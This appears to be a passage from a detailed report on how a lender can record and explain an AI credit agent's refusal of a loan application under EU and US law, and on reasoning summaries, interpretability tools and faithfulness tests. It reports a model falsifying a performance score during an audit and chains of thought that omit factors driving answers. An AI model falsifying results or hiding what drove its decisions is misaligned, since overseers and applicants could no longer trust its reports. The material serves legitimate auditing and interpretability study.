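Logs for the minimum period would thus fit on a memory stick, and ten years of logs would take up about one terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary hard disk. Storing duplicate text would increase these totals considerably. If the lender also saved a full prompt of 30 kB for each of ten model calls, a run would take up 440 kB and the total for 183 days would be about 161 GB, which is still cheap to store. Storage cost is therefore not a plausible reason for a lender to delete its logs after six months, but low cost doesn't give it a right to keep them longer.

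Reading the logs is much more expensive. The reasoning from one run is about 11,000 words, at roughly three words to four tokens, and takes a person about 45 minutes to read. Reading it for all 2,000 applications would take 1,500 hours a day, or nearly 190 full-time employees, not counting the time to read the events. In practice, staff will read a small sample, along with any application that triggers an alert or a complaint. The lender will need software to search the rest, and it can't assume that someone has noticed a problem just because it is in the log.

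## Whether the law asks for an agent's reasons

The log of A-17 records what the agent read and did, but contains no readable record of why it declined the application. Whether this puts the lender in breach depends on who is asking and under which provision. Article 12 of the AI Act concerns events, while other provisions of the Act, as well as the GDPR and US credit law, refer to interpretation, explanation or reasons. An answer that satisfies one of these provisions may not satisfy another.

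### What overseers must be able to interpret

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what might help, so a provider doesn't have to build one that explains every output.

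An employee can interpret an output correctly without knowing what caused it. For A-17, she would need to know that "decline" followed a "marginal" affordability result, that the lender's policy also allowed an approval, and that the agent occasionally fails to disregard settled defaults, as it did in 4 of the 500 pairs in the lender's test. If she then saw the default in the statement summary, she would have good grounds to reopen the case, which would probably be enough for Article 14 even though she couldn't tell whether the default had affected the decision.

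She would also need time to review the refusal before the letter goes out. The agent requested the refusal at 10:14:19 and the letter went out three seconds later, so nobody could have intervened. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, uses a person's ability to intervene as an example of something a bare action log can't establish, because the log records the action but not whether anyone had the authority and time to stop it. When the agent declines a marginal application that mentions a default, the lender could hold the letter until an employee has checked the refusal.

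Janssen thinks Article 14 is a stronger basis than Article 12 for demanding better records. He argues that if a record can't settle a question, it can't serve as evidence that anyone could oversee the system effectively on that question. This is a good argument for recording who held authority and when, but it doesn't cover the agent's reasons, because he limits it to facts about specific events and expressly excludes explainability.

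### What the applicant can ask for under Article 86

Article 86, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives an affected person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers the systems in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A deployer couldn't avoid this duty by having an employee sign each refusal, because the article covers decisions that people make based on the system's output.

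The agent's role in A-17 is easy to explain because it decided the application alone, but the main elements of the decision are harder to explain. The lender could write that the applicant has 360 euros left each month for an instalment of 290, and that its rules allow it to refuse at such a small margin. That would be an accurate justification. But if the default led to the refusal, the letter would omit the element the applicant could most easily contest, since the lender's policy is to disregard that default. The article doesn't specify whether "main elements" means the grounds on which the lender relies or the factors that produced the result.

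It would be safer for the lender to disclose that the agent also read about the default, and to have an employee decide the application again without that information. The applicant would then get an explanation of a decision whose inputs the lender controlled.

The start date of Article 86 is not entirely clear either. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the EU AI Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Under the Act's *Article 113*, as amended, provisions outside the listed exceptions apply from 2 August 2026. Article 86 therefore appears to have applied since then, sixteen months before the logging duty starts.

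The right in Article 86 probably already applies, because it covers only high-risk systems and Annex III itself lists them. A lender could object, with some force, that Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk and is in one of the postponed sections, so no system can fall under Article 86 until 2 December 2027. The European Union gave late standards as a reason for the delay, but a lender can explain a refusal without them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out the dates but doesn't address Article 86. The lender would gain little from the objection anyway, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the GDPR gives many refused applicants a similar one.

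### The GDPR and the ten-euro phone contract

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contractual necessity or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

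The agent decided A-17 alone, so both articles apply. They might have applied even if an employee had formally made the decision. Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the 2023 SCHUFA judgment. In that case, the EU's highest court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. SCHUFA concerned scores that one company supplied to another, but a lender whose staff confirm almost every recommendation shouldn't assume that their involvement takes its refusals outside Article 22.

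The leading judgment on what the company must explain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a woman, whom the Court calls CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score showing very good credit, although its actual assessment had rated her not creditworthy. An expert for the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and a list of scores from the months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

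The Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company must provide this explanation even if the system is complex. If it wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data, it must submit them to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A national rule that normally lets trade secrets override the right of access is therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

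For A-17, the lender therefore can't answer the applicant by sending the full log. It also can't answer with its policy on settled defaults if the agent didn't follow that policy, because the Court requires a company to explain the principles it *actually* applied. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the actual assessment differed from the one it had described to CK.

The lender knows the procedure, since the harness follows it, but it doesn't know what principles the model used to weigh a default against a margin of 70 euros. The supplier's encrypted block may contain some evidence, but the lender can't read it or submit it to a court in readable form. The Court didn't have to consider this difficulty, because Dun & Bradstreet presumably had a formula and could look up the principles it had applied.

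The judgment also suggests a way to deal with this. The Court of Justice of the European Union thought the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result. The lender can produce this kind of answer by experiment. Suppose it reruns A-17 twenty times and the agent declines sixteen times, but declines only twice in twenty runs without the sentence about the default. The lender could then tell the applicant that the sentence made a refusal much more likely in the reruns, and it would have a problem to fix. The reruns wouldn't prove what happened in the original run. The Court also left the question to the national judge in that case, so companies can't treat the method as sufficient everywhere.

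### The US rule on specific reasons

US credit law is more explicit about the factors behind a refusal. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must also give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender can't simply cite its internal standards or a score that was too low.

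*Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A plausible reason that played no part in the decision would therefore breach the rule. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

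Suppose the lender refused a US applicant on the same facts as A-17. The CFPB's interpretation distinguishes between scoring systems and "judgmental" systems. In a scoring system, the reasons must come from the factors scored. In a judgmental system, they must come from what the person making the decision actually reviewed. The agent fits neither description well. It doesn't assign points to factors, so the lender can't use the suggested methods for finding those on which the applicant scored furthest below average. It isn't a person either, and if the lender treated it as one, the log would show what it reviewed but not which of those facts were the principal reasons.

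The interpretation also covers applications that score in a grey band and then go to a person for judgment. If that person refuses the application, the notice must include reasons from both stages. A-17 followed a similar path, because the affordability tool returned "marginal" and the model made the final choice. By analogy, if the model had relied on the default, the notice would have to list "past default" as well as the margin, and the lender would be telling the applicant in writing that it had broken its own policy.

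A CFPB circular (2023) concluded that lenders using AI may not choose reasons from a sample checklist when those reasons don't accurately identify why they refused someone credit. The agency withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2022 circular on credit decisions by complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

The withdrawals didn't change the regulation. According to the notes to the sample forms, which CustomsMobile reproduces from the Federal Reserve's version, ticking a listed reason still isn't enough if the lender didn't actually use that factor. A rule amending Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists its three main changes. The rule removes the test for disparate impact, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special-purpose credit programmes. None of these changes concerns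 the reasons for a refusal, so a US lender that uses an agent must still give accurate ones.

### How far Article 12 reaches

These provisions help with a dispute over whether Article 12 requires logs to show an agent's reasons. On a narrow reading, a credit agent's log complies if it records the relevant events, even if nobody can work out from it why the agent refused an applicant. On a wide reading, the log must contain enough to reconstruct why, because the article is meant to ensure traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. No court appears to have ruled on this, which is unsurprising because the article will not apply to such systems for more than a year.

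The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the narrow reading considerable support. The duty is to enable the recording of *events*, and what the agent gave weight to isn't an event in the way a tool call is. The article's only list of minimum contents, for biometric identification, includes the input that led to a match but not the reason it was classed as a match. A false match can lead the police to the wrong person, so if legislators had wanted reasons in logs, this would have been an obvious place to require them.

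Supporters of the narrow reading can also argue that the Act deals with interpretation in Article 14 and with explanation in Article 86, so Article 12 must be about something else. This argument would be weak on its own, because a duty to record reasons could exist alongside a duty to explain them to applicants.

The phrase "traceability of the functioning" is the best support for the wide reading. A credit agent functions by turning facts about people into decisions, and someone who can't tell how it reached a decision from those facts has arguably not traced its functioning. The log must also help to identify situations that may present a risk, including a risk to fundamental rights. If the log leaves out the agent's reasons, a refusal caused by the applicant's ethnic origin could look exactly like a fair one.

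But traceability is the paragraph's stated aim, and the duty that follows is narrower. The log must record events relevant to the three purposes that the article lists. The lender can identify a possible risk by comparing thousands of applications, without knowing the reason for any one refusal. The draft European standard supports the narrower reading, because its test of traceability doesn't depend on why the system made a particular decision. The wide reading would also require a record that no lender can currently produce with certainty. That difficulty wouldn't excuse a lender from a clear duty, but it is a reason to doubt that legislators imposed one in such indirect language.

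The wide reading is more convincing for text that the system has already produced. If the supplier returns a readable reasoning summary, its arrival is an event, and its contents may be relevant to a risk. If the summaries for fifty refusals mentioned settled defaults and the lender had set its software to discard every summary, the lender would struggle to argue that its log was fit for identifying risks. The law's wording therefore seems to support a duty to keep relevant reasoning text where it exists, but not a duty to create a true account of what caused each decision.

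### People also give reasons that didn't cause their choices

A lender might object that the law shouldn't expect more of an agent than of a loan officer. An officer who refuses A-17 and writes "insufficient margin" may have been put off by the old default without realising it.

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gathered the best-known evidence for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, which they presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and to explain their choice. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had influenced them, nearly everyone denied it.

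Another study in the paper is closer to lending. Students judged a job applicant from a file, and the researchers varied details between groups, such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at an interview, to measure how much each one affected the judgments. On most questions, the students' reports of what had influenced them did not match the measured effects well. The reports closely resembled the guesses of people who had only been told which kinds of detail the file contained. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgments by drawing on common beliefs about what influences such judgments, rather than by observing their own thinking. These explanations can still be correct if the common beliefs are correct.

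Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) challenged this conclusion in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*. They objected that the researchers knew the effect of each detail only because they could compare groups, whereas each student had seen just one version of the file. When they reanalysed the job-applicant data, they found signs that students had some insight into their own judgments. They thought psychologists should ask when people can report accurately rather than whether they can. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people report more reliably on what they are attending to during a task than on their reasons when asked afterwards.

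The stockings study also has an innocent explanation. In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) suggest that people inspected the pairs from left to right and compared each with the one before. Position would then have affected only the order of the comparisons, and people may have been right to deny choosing a pair because of where it lay.

The evidence shows that a fluent, sincere explanation can be wrong, not that people are always wrong about their reasons. Researchers have found comparable omissions in the reasoning that language models write. Smith and Miller's objection is also useful to the lender. The agent handled A-17 only once, with the default in the summary, so even an honest report from it would lack a comparison. The lender can make that comparison by running the application again without the default. It couldn't do this with a loan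 officer, because the officer would remember the case.

### Where a good justification is enough

The law can work despite unreliable self-knowledge because it often requires only a justification that someone else can check. EU institutions must state the reasons for their legal acts, and judges use these statements to check whether the facts and the law support the acts. They don't normally ask what an official was thinking. A lender's statement that its policy allows refusals at a margin of 70 euros can be checked in the same way.

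Sometimes the actual reason matters as well. EU courts can annul an act if an institution used its powers for an improper purpose, even if a proper purpose would have supported the same act. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court accepted that the government had the power to ask about citizenship in the census, but sent the decision back because the evidence indicated that the government's stated reason, helping to enforce voting rights, was contrived. Similarly, a lender that refused someone because of her ethnic origin couldn't defend itself against a discrimination claim by showing that her income was also too low. Under EU rules on racial discrimination, once she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the lender has to prove that there was none.

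The agent's record is much better at supplying some of these answers than others.

| Question about A-17 | Where the law asks it | What the record can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Do the lender's rules support the refusal? | Duties to justify a decision; Article 86, if "main elements" means grounds | The figures, the policy and the "marginal" result, which anyone can check |
| Which personal data did the agent receive? | GDPR | The full prompt, including the sentence about the default |
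| Would different data have changed the result? | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, as one possible form of explanation | The inputs for reruns, but not the answer |
| Which factors were the principal reasons? | Regulation B; Article 86, if "main elements" means causes | Candidates only; any reasoning text is further evidence of uncertain reliability |
| Did the applicant's ethnic origin play a part? | Discrimination law | No direct answer; data for comparing many applications |

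The lender can make the harder questions easier to answer by changing what reaches the model. If the harness removed every mention of a settled default from the statement summary before the agent saw it, and the log kept both versions, the lender could show that those mentions played no part in the refusal, even without knowing anything else about why the agent declined.

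## Choosing a form in which to record reasoning

Removing settled defaults from the prompt would rule out one explanation for the refusal of A-17 but would not show which explanation is right. If the lender also wants a record of why the agent declined, it can choose among several kinds, from the text the model writes for itself to a rule that anyone can recalculate. The model supplier controls access to many of these records.

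### The raw chain of thought

The model writes its chain of thought before it gives a decision, and what it writes next depends partly on that text. For A-17, the model might compare the 360 euros left each month with the 290-euro instalment, mention the default, and at first favour approval before reaching a different conclusion. The chain of thought can omit what drove the decision, as later experiments show, but it is usually the fullest written evidence available.

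The three big suppliers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, don't give API customers the raw text of a model's reasoning. They provide a summary and an encrypted version instead, as *Gemini thinking* describes for Google. Customers still pay for every hidden token, and a single OpenAI response can use tens of thousands of them.

Customers used to have more access to models' full reasoning. In October 2025, Anthropic still returned it for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and told the rare customers who needed it for Claude 4 models to contact its sales team. The lender could ask its supplier whether any such arrangement is available now.

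Otherwise, the lender could switch to an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose developer publishes the trained weights so that others can run it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends that the software serving the model return the raw chain of thought unless the request excludes it. The lender would also have its own copy of the model, so it could rerun A-17 in 2029. But it would have to pay for hardware or a hosting company, and test whether the model reads bank statements as well as the one it replaces.

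Sometimes there is no chain of thought to save. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, Claude may skip it on a simple request. On some Claude models, the harness can force a call to a particular tool, and the response then starts with that call and contains no reasoning. A lender that forced its agent to call the decision tool to make the log tidier could lose the reasoning it wanted to keep.

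### Why suppliers withhold it

The main reason is distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes illicit campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to collect reasoning from advanced models. A model trained this way can acquire capabilities relevant to cyberattacks or weapons without the original's safeguards. Anthropic also notes that reasoning can contain private information, which encryption protects if somebody leaks a transcript. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety as the reason for using summaries with two older models, o3 and o4-mini, but doesn't elaborate.

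The privacy argument has little force against the lender, which already holds the applicant's bank statements. The distillation argument is stronger, because a supplier can't easily distinguish a lender that stores 2,000 chains of thought a day for audits from a competitor that collects them for training. But it hardly applies when an investigation needs only a single chain of thought, because one is useless as a training set. The supplier could decrypt the reasoning on A-17 for an auditor at little risk, though the lender would have to negotiate this in its contract.

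Without such a clause, the lender is responsible for the refusal but can't read the best written evidence about it. Telling the agent to copy its reasoning into the answer isn't a safe workaround, because several recent Claude models may refuse such a request. Anthropic labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction". The lender should instead ask the agent for the grounds of the decision, and test before release whether the wording makes the model refuse.

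### Summaries written by another model

At Anthropic, the reasoning summary is written by a different model from the one the customer chose, and the chosen model never receives the summary. Customers pay for the original reasoning, not the summary, so requesting a summary doesn't raise the token bill. OpenAI also uses summarisers.

The lender has to request summaries, because OpenAI and Google omit them by default, as does Anthropic on its newer models. The summary for A-17 could therefore be missing because nobody changed the default setting. Some summaries will be missing even when they are switched on. Google warns that the field may be empty if the model did little reasoning. In a developer forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply apparently from OpenAI staff describes missing summaries as a known problem for o3, particularly when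 a request includes tools. The credit agent's requests always include tools, so the lender should measure how often its own model returns a summary.

A summary can also read like the model's own account of its reasoning. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a user asks for the capital of France. The summary, written in the first person, mentions that it might be nice to hint at the city's charm, but the answer just names Paris. A reader can't tell how much of the original reasoning concerned that idea or why the model dropped it.

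For A-17, omissions are the bigger danger. Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the key ideas, but the summariser has no information about the lender's policy of disregarding settled defaults, so it could drop a brief mention of the default as a minor detail. The lender can therefore treat a mention of the default as useful evidence, but can't conclude much from its absence. OpenAI and Google also report how many reasoning tokens the model used, and the lender should log that number. If the model used 6,000 tokens on A-17 and the summary has 80 words, an investigator at least knows how much is missing.

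### Encrypted reasoning

Customers receive the encrypted version so they can send it back with the next request and the model can continue where it stopped. The lender can include this encrypted block in its hash chain on the day of the decision. If the supplier ever agreed to decrypt the block, the lender, which may by then hold the only copy, could show that nobody had replaced it since that day. Anthropic's servers can also verify that Claude produced the block.

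The block is useful only under narrow conditions. OpenAI discards it from a request if the customer has switched to another family of models, a less capable model or another organisation's account. On some of Anthropic's newest models, only the account that created the block or a linked account can use it. Google Cloud requires customers to use the block in the same conversation and project and with the same model, and tells them never to shorten or split it.

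Editing the earlier conversation can also make a block unusable at all three suppliers. This is another reason to encrypt the logged bank statements instead of redacting them. If the lender deleted a relative's name from the only copy of the prompt, it could no longer resend the original conversation. These restrictions apply to automated requests. A supplier might be able to decrypt an old block by hand, but the lender shouldn't assume so without a written promise.

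### Rationales before and after the decision

A stated rationale is easier to obtain because the model writes it for people to read. Between tool calls, some recent Claude models write short progress updates on what they have found and will do next. OpenAI's models can produce similar "commentary" messages. Claude's updates aren't dependable enough to record every refusal, because Claude may skip them and writes fewer in long chains of tool calls, and the customer receives them only in summarised form.

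The lender could instead rely on a "reason" field placed before the decision in the decision tool. Models produce text in order, so the reason could then influence the decision. But the model may already have chosen "decline" in its hidden chain of thought and written a reason to fit. Recording the reason in advance still has a practical use because the harness can check it before the letter goes out. The harness could hold any refusal whose stated reason mentions a settled default, but it would miss a refusal where the default mattered and the reason mentioned only the margin.

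The lender can also ask for a rationale after the decision, which requires one more model call. If it gives the agent the log of A-17 in a new conversation, the agent has no better evidence than any other reader of the log. If it continues the original conversation with the encrypted block intact, the agent may be able to draw on its earlier reasoning, depending on the model and its settings. OpenAI's older models, for example, ignore reasoning from earlier turns by default. An answer that used this reasoning would be better informed, but it would still describe the text the model wrote, which may not match the computation behind it.

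*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), cites earlier Anthropic research in which researchers asked a model how it had added two numbers. The model's account had little to do with how it had reached the result. If this can happen with a sum, the lender shouldn't rely on the agent's account of how it weighed a default against a margin of 70 euros.

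### Reading the model's internal state

For every token, a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these activations represent. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, a method that converts the activations at one point into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output, whether or not it ever does.

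They begin by measuring how a small change in the activations *h* at layer ℓ and position *t* in the text would affect the final layer, at that position or a later one, *t′*. They then average the effect over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This gives one matrix, or grid of numbers, for each layer. To read a set of activations, they multiply it by the matrix and apply the model's usual last step, W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

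$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The norm function rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because of the averaging, the lens shows what the activations tend to make the model output across contexts, rather than how the model uses them in one context.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the method with a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the readout, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. This is stronger evidence than any written rationale, because changing the supposed cause changed the answer. The lens has also been useful on more realistic tasks. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model falsified a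 performance score, and "manipulation" appeared in the readout as it typed the false values.

Suppose the supplier applied the lens to A-17 and found "default" near the top of the list just before the model requested a refusal. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens shows which concepts are present, but not how the model relates them. The model might have been counting the default against the applicant or applying the instruction to disregard it. That instruction could even have put the word on the list. When the researchers told Claude not to think about something, the concept appeared more strongly than if they had not mentioned it.

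If "default" didn't appear, that wouldn't rule it out either. The patterns the lens detects account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. In one experiment, the researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one. Claude then named the language as French, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Information about the language evidently affected the text by a route the edit didn't change, and a default could affect a credit decision in the same way.

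The lens has more basic limits too. It can only name concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, who haven't measured how often this happens. Other tools have different weaknesses. A probe, a small program trained to detect one chosen concept, may find information that the model holds but doesn't use. Some methods describe activations in full sentences, but they take more compute and may describe things that aren't in the activations.

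Dehaene and colleagues regard the work as a landmark in consciousness research, but they suspect that the lens's readings may differ from how the model actually works, much as people's accounts of their own thinking can differ from how they think. This is a serious concern for record-keeping because the method starts by looking for what the model is disposed to say. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose commentary appears alongside theirs, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

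None of this is ready for routine logging. API customers generally can't obtain activations, and storing them would take far more space than storing text. A model with 80 layers of 8,000 numbers each, stored in 2 bytes per number, would produce 1.28 megabytes per token, or about 19 gigabytes for the 15,000 reasoning tokens of one application. At 2,000 applications a day, the lender would store 38 terabytes, compared with 280 megabytes for all the text. Keeping only the ten highest-ranked words at each layer would still leave 12 million words per application. Nobody appears to have established how often such readings are right about decisions like A-17, so an auditor wouldn't know how much weight to give them.

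A lender with an open-weight model wouldn't need to store activations. These depend on the model and the text it processes, so the lender could keep both and, if someone complained, recompute the activations with only small numerical differences. Anthropic has published code for the lens, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The lender would still need a specialist to interpret the results.

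### Making the decision checkable

The lender could also change the agent so that less depends on the explanations the model generates for its own decisions. The lender's policy lets the agent choose what to do after a "marginal" result but gives no criterion for that choice, so no record of the inputs can explain why the agent declined A-17.

Suppose the lender had replaced this discretion with a fixed rule before A-17 arrived. The model still reads the documents and extracts the figures, but ordinary code approves the loan if the money left after the instalment is at least 5% of the applicant's monthly income, and declines it otherwise. For A-17, the threshold is 122.50 euros and only 70 are left, so the code declines the application.

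A free-text rationale for the same refusal might read: "The applicant's budget leaves little room for the instalment, and the overall profile suggests an elevated risk of repayment difficulties." An auditor could roughly check the first half against the affordability figures. The second half could refer to the default, the two open loans or nothing in particular. The decision record below, also invented, would be much more useful to an auditor.

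| Field | Entry for A-17 | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 2,450 euros, with references to three salary payments; extracted by the model | Whether the payments appear in the statements |
| Existing loans | 610 euros a month; copied by code from the bureau's reply | Whether the figure matches the logged reply |
| Living costs | 1,480 euros, with a list of 61 payments; selected by the model | Whether the total is right, and whether each payment belongs there, which is partly a matter of judgement |
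| Instalment | 290 euros; calculated from the loan terms | Whether the calculation is right |
| Rule and threshold | Affordability rule, version 2; at least 5% of income, or 122.50 euros, must be left | Whether this version was in force, and whether it is lawful and sensible |
| Result | 70 euros left, decline; decided by code | Whether the rule gives the same result again |
| Settled default | Mentioned in the statements; not an input to the rule | Whether the code ignores it, but not whether it affected the model's choice of living costs |

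Each entry in a decision record shows whether code or the model supplied it. Without that information, the record can be a free-text rationale split into fields. Suppliers offer structured outputs, which make a model fill in a fixed set of fields, but the model can still put a false reason in the right field. Under the lender's current policy, the agent could fill in every field correctly and still leave out why it declined a marginal application that it was free to approve.

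The last row of the table also shows a problem the new design doesn't solve. A model that has just read about a default might be stricter about which payments count as living costs. In A-17, moving 60 euros of payments out of that category would raise the amount left to 130 euros and turn the refusal into an approval. The lender can reduce this risk by having the model classify the payments without knowing about the default. An auditor can then check the disputed payments, which is much easier than judging what the model meant by "overall profile".

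The lender gives up flexibility in return. Suppose one of the applicant's two loans ends in two months, which will free 180 euros a month. A loan officer or a capable agent might notice this and approve the application, but under the rule the lender must decline it. The lender could add an exception for loans that are about to end, and later others for seasonal work or parental leave, but it can't anticipate every case. It could also refer applications near the threshold to staff, who would have to give their own reasons.

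A fixed rule can also be unfair to everyone it applies to, though an unfair rule is easier to find and correct than an unfair tendency in a model. Fixed rules suit credit decisions because lenders can state in advance what makes a loan affordable. They would suit an agent that investigates software faults much less well, because nobody can write a threshold for which file to examine next. Such an agent could still have checkable steps, such as a required test before a change goes live, but its choices between those steps would depend on the model.

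It makes sense for the lender to keep the credit agent's summaries and encrypted blocks, because they cost little to store and would be hard to obtain later. But the lender should design the decision record first and use it to answer complaints.

| Form | Who can obtain it | What it can show | How it can mislead | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | The supplier, or anyone who runs an open-weight model | Options and facts that the model wrote about before acting | It may omit what drove the decision | Running a model, and protecting more personal data |
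| Reasoning summary | API customers who switch it on, if the model returns one | The main points of the chain of thought, as another model condensed them | It may drop a decisive detail and reads like first-hand testimony | Little beyond storage |
| Encrypted reasoning | API customers, but only the supplier can read it | Nothing until the supplier decrypts it | It makes the log look more complete than it is | Little storage, plus negotiating for decryption |
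| Rationale before the action | Anyone who builds an agent | The grounds the model gave before acting, which code can check | The model may have settled on the action already | A few more tokens |
| Rationale afterwards | Anyone who can still query the model | A possible explanation to investigate | It may be a plausible reconstruction | One more model call |
| Internal readings | The supplier, or specialists with an open-weight model | Concepts active in the model, and sometimes their effect on the answer | A concept may be present without mattering, or matter without appearing | Expert time and computing power for each case |
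| Decision record | Anyone who builds an agent | The evidence, rule and threshold, and the result if code decides | Fields that the model fills in may be wrong or chosen to fit | Design work and less flexibility |

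## Testing whether written reasoning names what drove the action

An auditor can use a decision record to recalculate whatever code decided, but the model still chooses some of the credit agent's steps. The lender may want to read the model's reasoning for those steps. Suppose the supplier agrees to decrypt the reasoning on A-17. Before relying on it, the lender needs to know how faithful such text is, meaning how fully it names the factors that drove the action. Researchers have measured this since 2023, first with exam questions and more recently with loan applications and agents that use tools.

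### Why a test has to change something

Nobody can establish that written reasoning is faithful just by reading it. Suppose the model declined application A-17 and wrote that 70 euros was too thin a margin. It could have written the same text if it had declined because of the old default. The lender therefore has to rerun the application without the default and, if the decision changes, check whether the default appears in the original reasoning.

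Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness into four conditions. Each written step must matter to the answer, so a step fails if negating it leaves the answer unchanged. The conclusion must depend on the steps, which rules out a justification the model wrote for a choice it had already made. The text must disclose all the critical causes, though it need not describe every internal computation. The reasoning should also be sound, but they relax this condition because a model can report bad reasoning accurately.

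If the default led to the refusal and the text left it out, the text would be incomplete, even if every sentence about the margin had also influenced the decision. Researchers test completeness by planting a factor in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. They test whether the written steps influence the decision by editing them and checking whether the decision changes. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

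### Planted hints in exam questions

People first trusted chains of thought largely because models that wrote out their steps got more questions right and the text looked like real reasoning, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with example questions whose right answer always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the next question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued for whatever answer the model had picked.

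*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested this on newer models that companies had trained to reason at length before answering. Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer that the user seemed to favour or one that appeared in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not good evidence that a chain of thought discloses what influenced the answer.

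In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Because the rates vary so much, a lender can't apply one model's published rate to another model.

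The result also depends on which text the lender keeps. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. A log that contained only final messages would have omitted most of the acknowledgements.

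### Tests on loan decisions and tool results

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) points out that planted answers are becoming less useful because recent models often ignore them. If a hint doesn't change the answer, there is no influence for the reasoning to disclose. Newer tests therefore use factors that still affect the models.

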